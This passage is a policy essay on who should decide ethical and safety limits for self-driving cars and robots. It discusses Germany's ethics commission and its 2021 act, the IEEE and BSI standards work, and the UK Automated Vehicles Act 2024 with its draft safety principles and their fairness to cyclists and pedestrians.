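- Nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas between lives, or program answers to them that are beyond ethical dispute.
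- The car must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset one victim against another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on using age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, but the commission has the better argument, because an old woman on a crossing has the same right as a child not to be a target, even though the child's death may be a greater loss.

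The commission's position on numbers is harder to apply. If a car can steer towards one pedestrian or three, steering towards the one reduces the number of injuries but also seems to offset one victim against three. The two parts of the rule are easiest to reconcile if the programming is general and is set before anyone knows who will be in which group, because it then lowers everybody's risk. This is the reasoning behind Johanna's random seat, and it is weaker for anyone who usually walks or travels alone.

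Bracanović would avoid the conflict by giving cars no rules for choosing between lives. He argues that compulsory rules would use people merely as means. They could also spread fear, as a hospital would if it killed healthy patients for their organs. But a car without such rules still has to do something, and if it always brakes in a straight line, the risk falls on whoever is in front of it.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted part of the commission's list. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm, and the system must give human life the highest priority. If people's lives are in danger whatever the car does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act doesn't settle whether the car may choose one death over three, and it leaves out the rule protecting people who did not create the risk. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas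 Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the Act.

A commission's weakness is that nobody elected it. A philosopher may be better than most people at finding a contradiction in a rule, but this gives her no right to decide which risks others must bear. Germany used its commission sensibly, letting it propose rules while the legislature decided which to adopt.

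### Standards committees

Standards bodies do more detailed work, and Winfield and Jirotka describe how two of them turned ethical principles into guidance for engineers. In April 2016, BSI's subcommittee on robots published BS 8611, which includes a set of principles from a British research council. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) started with 13 committees on subjects from privacy to autonomous weapons. Their discussion document contained more than 100 issues and recommendations, and IEEE asked each committee which of its issues needed a new standard.

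By 2018, eleven working groups were drafting standards in what became the IEEE 7000 series. One was defining testable levels of transparency for users, accident investigators and others. IEEE 7000 itself, published in 2021, sets out a process for identifying what stakeholders value and turning it into design requirements. A company that follows the process still has to decide which values take priority when they conflict.

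Standards committees can define a test that different laboratories will apply in the same way, which few legislatures could do. But most standards are voluntary. Winfield and Jirotka say that standards sometimes need "teeth", meaning regulation that requires certification. Governments can also insist on compliance when they buy robots.

Compulsory standards again raise the question of who has the authority to set them. A committee of engineers can define levels of transparency, but the level chosen for a care home's robot affects residents who had no say in who sat on the committee.

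### A British law and its missing statement

A legislature can require companies to comply with the bounds it sets, and voters can replace its members. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the British government authorise self-driving vehicles that pass a test. To pass, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely" and "legally". The Act defines these as travelling to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, but it does not define "acceptably".

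The transport secretary must set out the detail in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary has to consult organisations representing the industry, road users and road safety, and then both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement. Until it takes effect, the government can't authorise any vehicle.

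At the start of December 2026, the statement of safety principles is still a draft. The Department for Transport published it on 17 June and took comments until September. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported in October that the department still had to analyse the responses. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would submit the final version for approval in 2027. An official copy of the Act from August 2026 marks the section on the statement as not yet in force.

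Self-driving taxis are already carrying passengers in London. According to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), Uber and the software company Wayve began taking bookings on 3 September, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel of each car.

### Why "careful and competent" is a moral standard

"At least as safe as a careful and competent human driver" looks like a performance bound. An engineer could count injuries per million miles for cars and for people and compare the two. But someone first has to decide which people. The Department for Transport recalls that the Law Commissions, official bodies that review the law, considered three standards:

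1. As safe as a competent and careful driver.
2. As safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault.
3. Safer overall than the average driver.

Suppose that for every 100 million miles, average drivers are involved in 100 injuries and careful, competent drivers in 70. A car involved in 85 meets standard 3 but not standard 1. Another car is never at fault, but it brakes so abruptly for real hazards that other drivers often hit it, and it is involved in 105. It could meet standard 2 and still fail standard 3. More crash data would make these figures more accurate but wouldn't show which standard to use.

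The draft compares cars with drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Including drunk drivers would make the standard easier to meet, but they are left out because nobody is entitled to drive drunk, and a car company shouldn't benefit from the fact that some people do. The standard is therefore based on what drivers owe the people around them.

Requiring cars only to match careful and competent drivers is also a moral choice, because the Act would allow a higher standard. The department chose equivalence mainly because a stricter rule could delay cars that are expected to save lives. Some respondents thought this standard too low for machines that never get tired. The choice depends on how one weighs the injuries a stricter standard would prevent against those human drivers would cause during the delay.

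The draft sets no numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions, because British trials are too small to test one. The department cites Waymo, an American operator, whose cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. That distance is still far short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed for deaths. The draft instead lists ten principles about behaviour, such as responding to hazards and driving predictably. This is reasonable given the missing data, but it leaves officials to judge how much of each behaviour is enough.

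### Fairness between road users

Two of the ten principles concern who bears the risk. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 requires them to interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and to be considerate around people such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.

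To see why a total isn't enough, suppose automated cars change a region's yearly road deaths like this, while people travel as much as before:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 100 | 55 | −45% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 25 | +25% |
| Total | 120 | 80 | −33% |

The roads are safer overall, which meets the Act's second aim, but more cyclists have died. Whether the cars breach principle 6 depends on what "disproportionate" means. An official could call the five extra deaths disproportionate because cyclists gained nothing in return, or proportionate because 45 other people survived.

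The government's earlier promise was firmer. PACTS (2024), a briefing on the Act, reports that the principle would aim to ensure that automated vehicles do not adversely affect vulnerable road users. The Department for Transport explains, in the same document as the draft, that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The cars in the table would fail both tests but might pass under the wording of principle 6.

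The government should restore the firmer wording. Waymo also claims 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists, so one operator's record suggests that every group can gain at once. If so, manufacturers could keep a promise that no group will lose with little difficulty. The promise would need to allow for chance, since deaths in a small group such as horse riders can rise in a year when nothing has changed. It would also need separate figures for each group, which several respondents requested.

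Of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question in the call for evidence, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness. One objection was that fairness has nothing to do with road safety, but that is true only if safety means total harm, regardless of who suffers it.

Clinch and Chamberlayne, writing for their law firm in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, criticise the wording of both principles. They want vehicles to minimise risk, not just "seek to" minimise it, and they consider "be considerate around" weaker than the standard expected of a careful driver. Even with firmer wording, the principles would not be hard constraints, because the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them but other considerations could still outweigh them.

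### Dividing the decision

Much of the argument over who should set a bound treats it as one decision, when there are at least three. Somebody decides which values count, somebody decides where the threshold lies, and somebody decides who may grant exceptions. Different bodies can take them:

| Decision | Robot in the old man's home | Car overtaking a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Which values count | The law protects his privacy and his control of his home | Parliament decides whether one group may lose so that others gain |
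| Where the threshold lies | He chooses the room and the distance | A regulator sets a limit on each group's risk, with technical help from a standards body |
| Who may grant exceptions | He does, in advance, within the law on emergencies | The regulator does, in advance and in public |

The two columns differ because different people bear the consequences. In both cases the manufacturer supplies information about what the machine can do and will often have to propose a default, but it shouldn't make any of the three decisions alone.

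Exceptions need the most care, because whoever grants them can undo the other two decisions. British law leaves much of the decision about exceptions until after the event. A car needs only an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law to pass the test, but a single infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend its authorisation. If a car crosses a solid line to get round a fallen tree, its manufacturer learns only afterwards whether the government accepts this. techUK wants officials to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. Publishing those classes beforehand would be better for everybody, including cyclists, who could then object to them.

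Splitting the decision also lets a later body weaken an earlier one's choice. If Parliament votes for fairness and a regulator then allows cyclists' risk to rise by 30%, the vote has little effect. Parliament should therefore see the threshold as well as the principle. The Act gives Parliament only partial control. Both Houses must approve the first statement of safety principles, but a revised one takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it. A later transport secretary would have to consult again, but could then weaken the protection for cyclists without a vote in either House.
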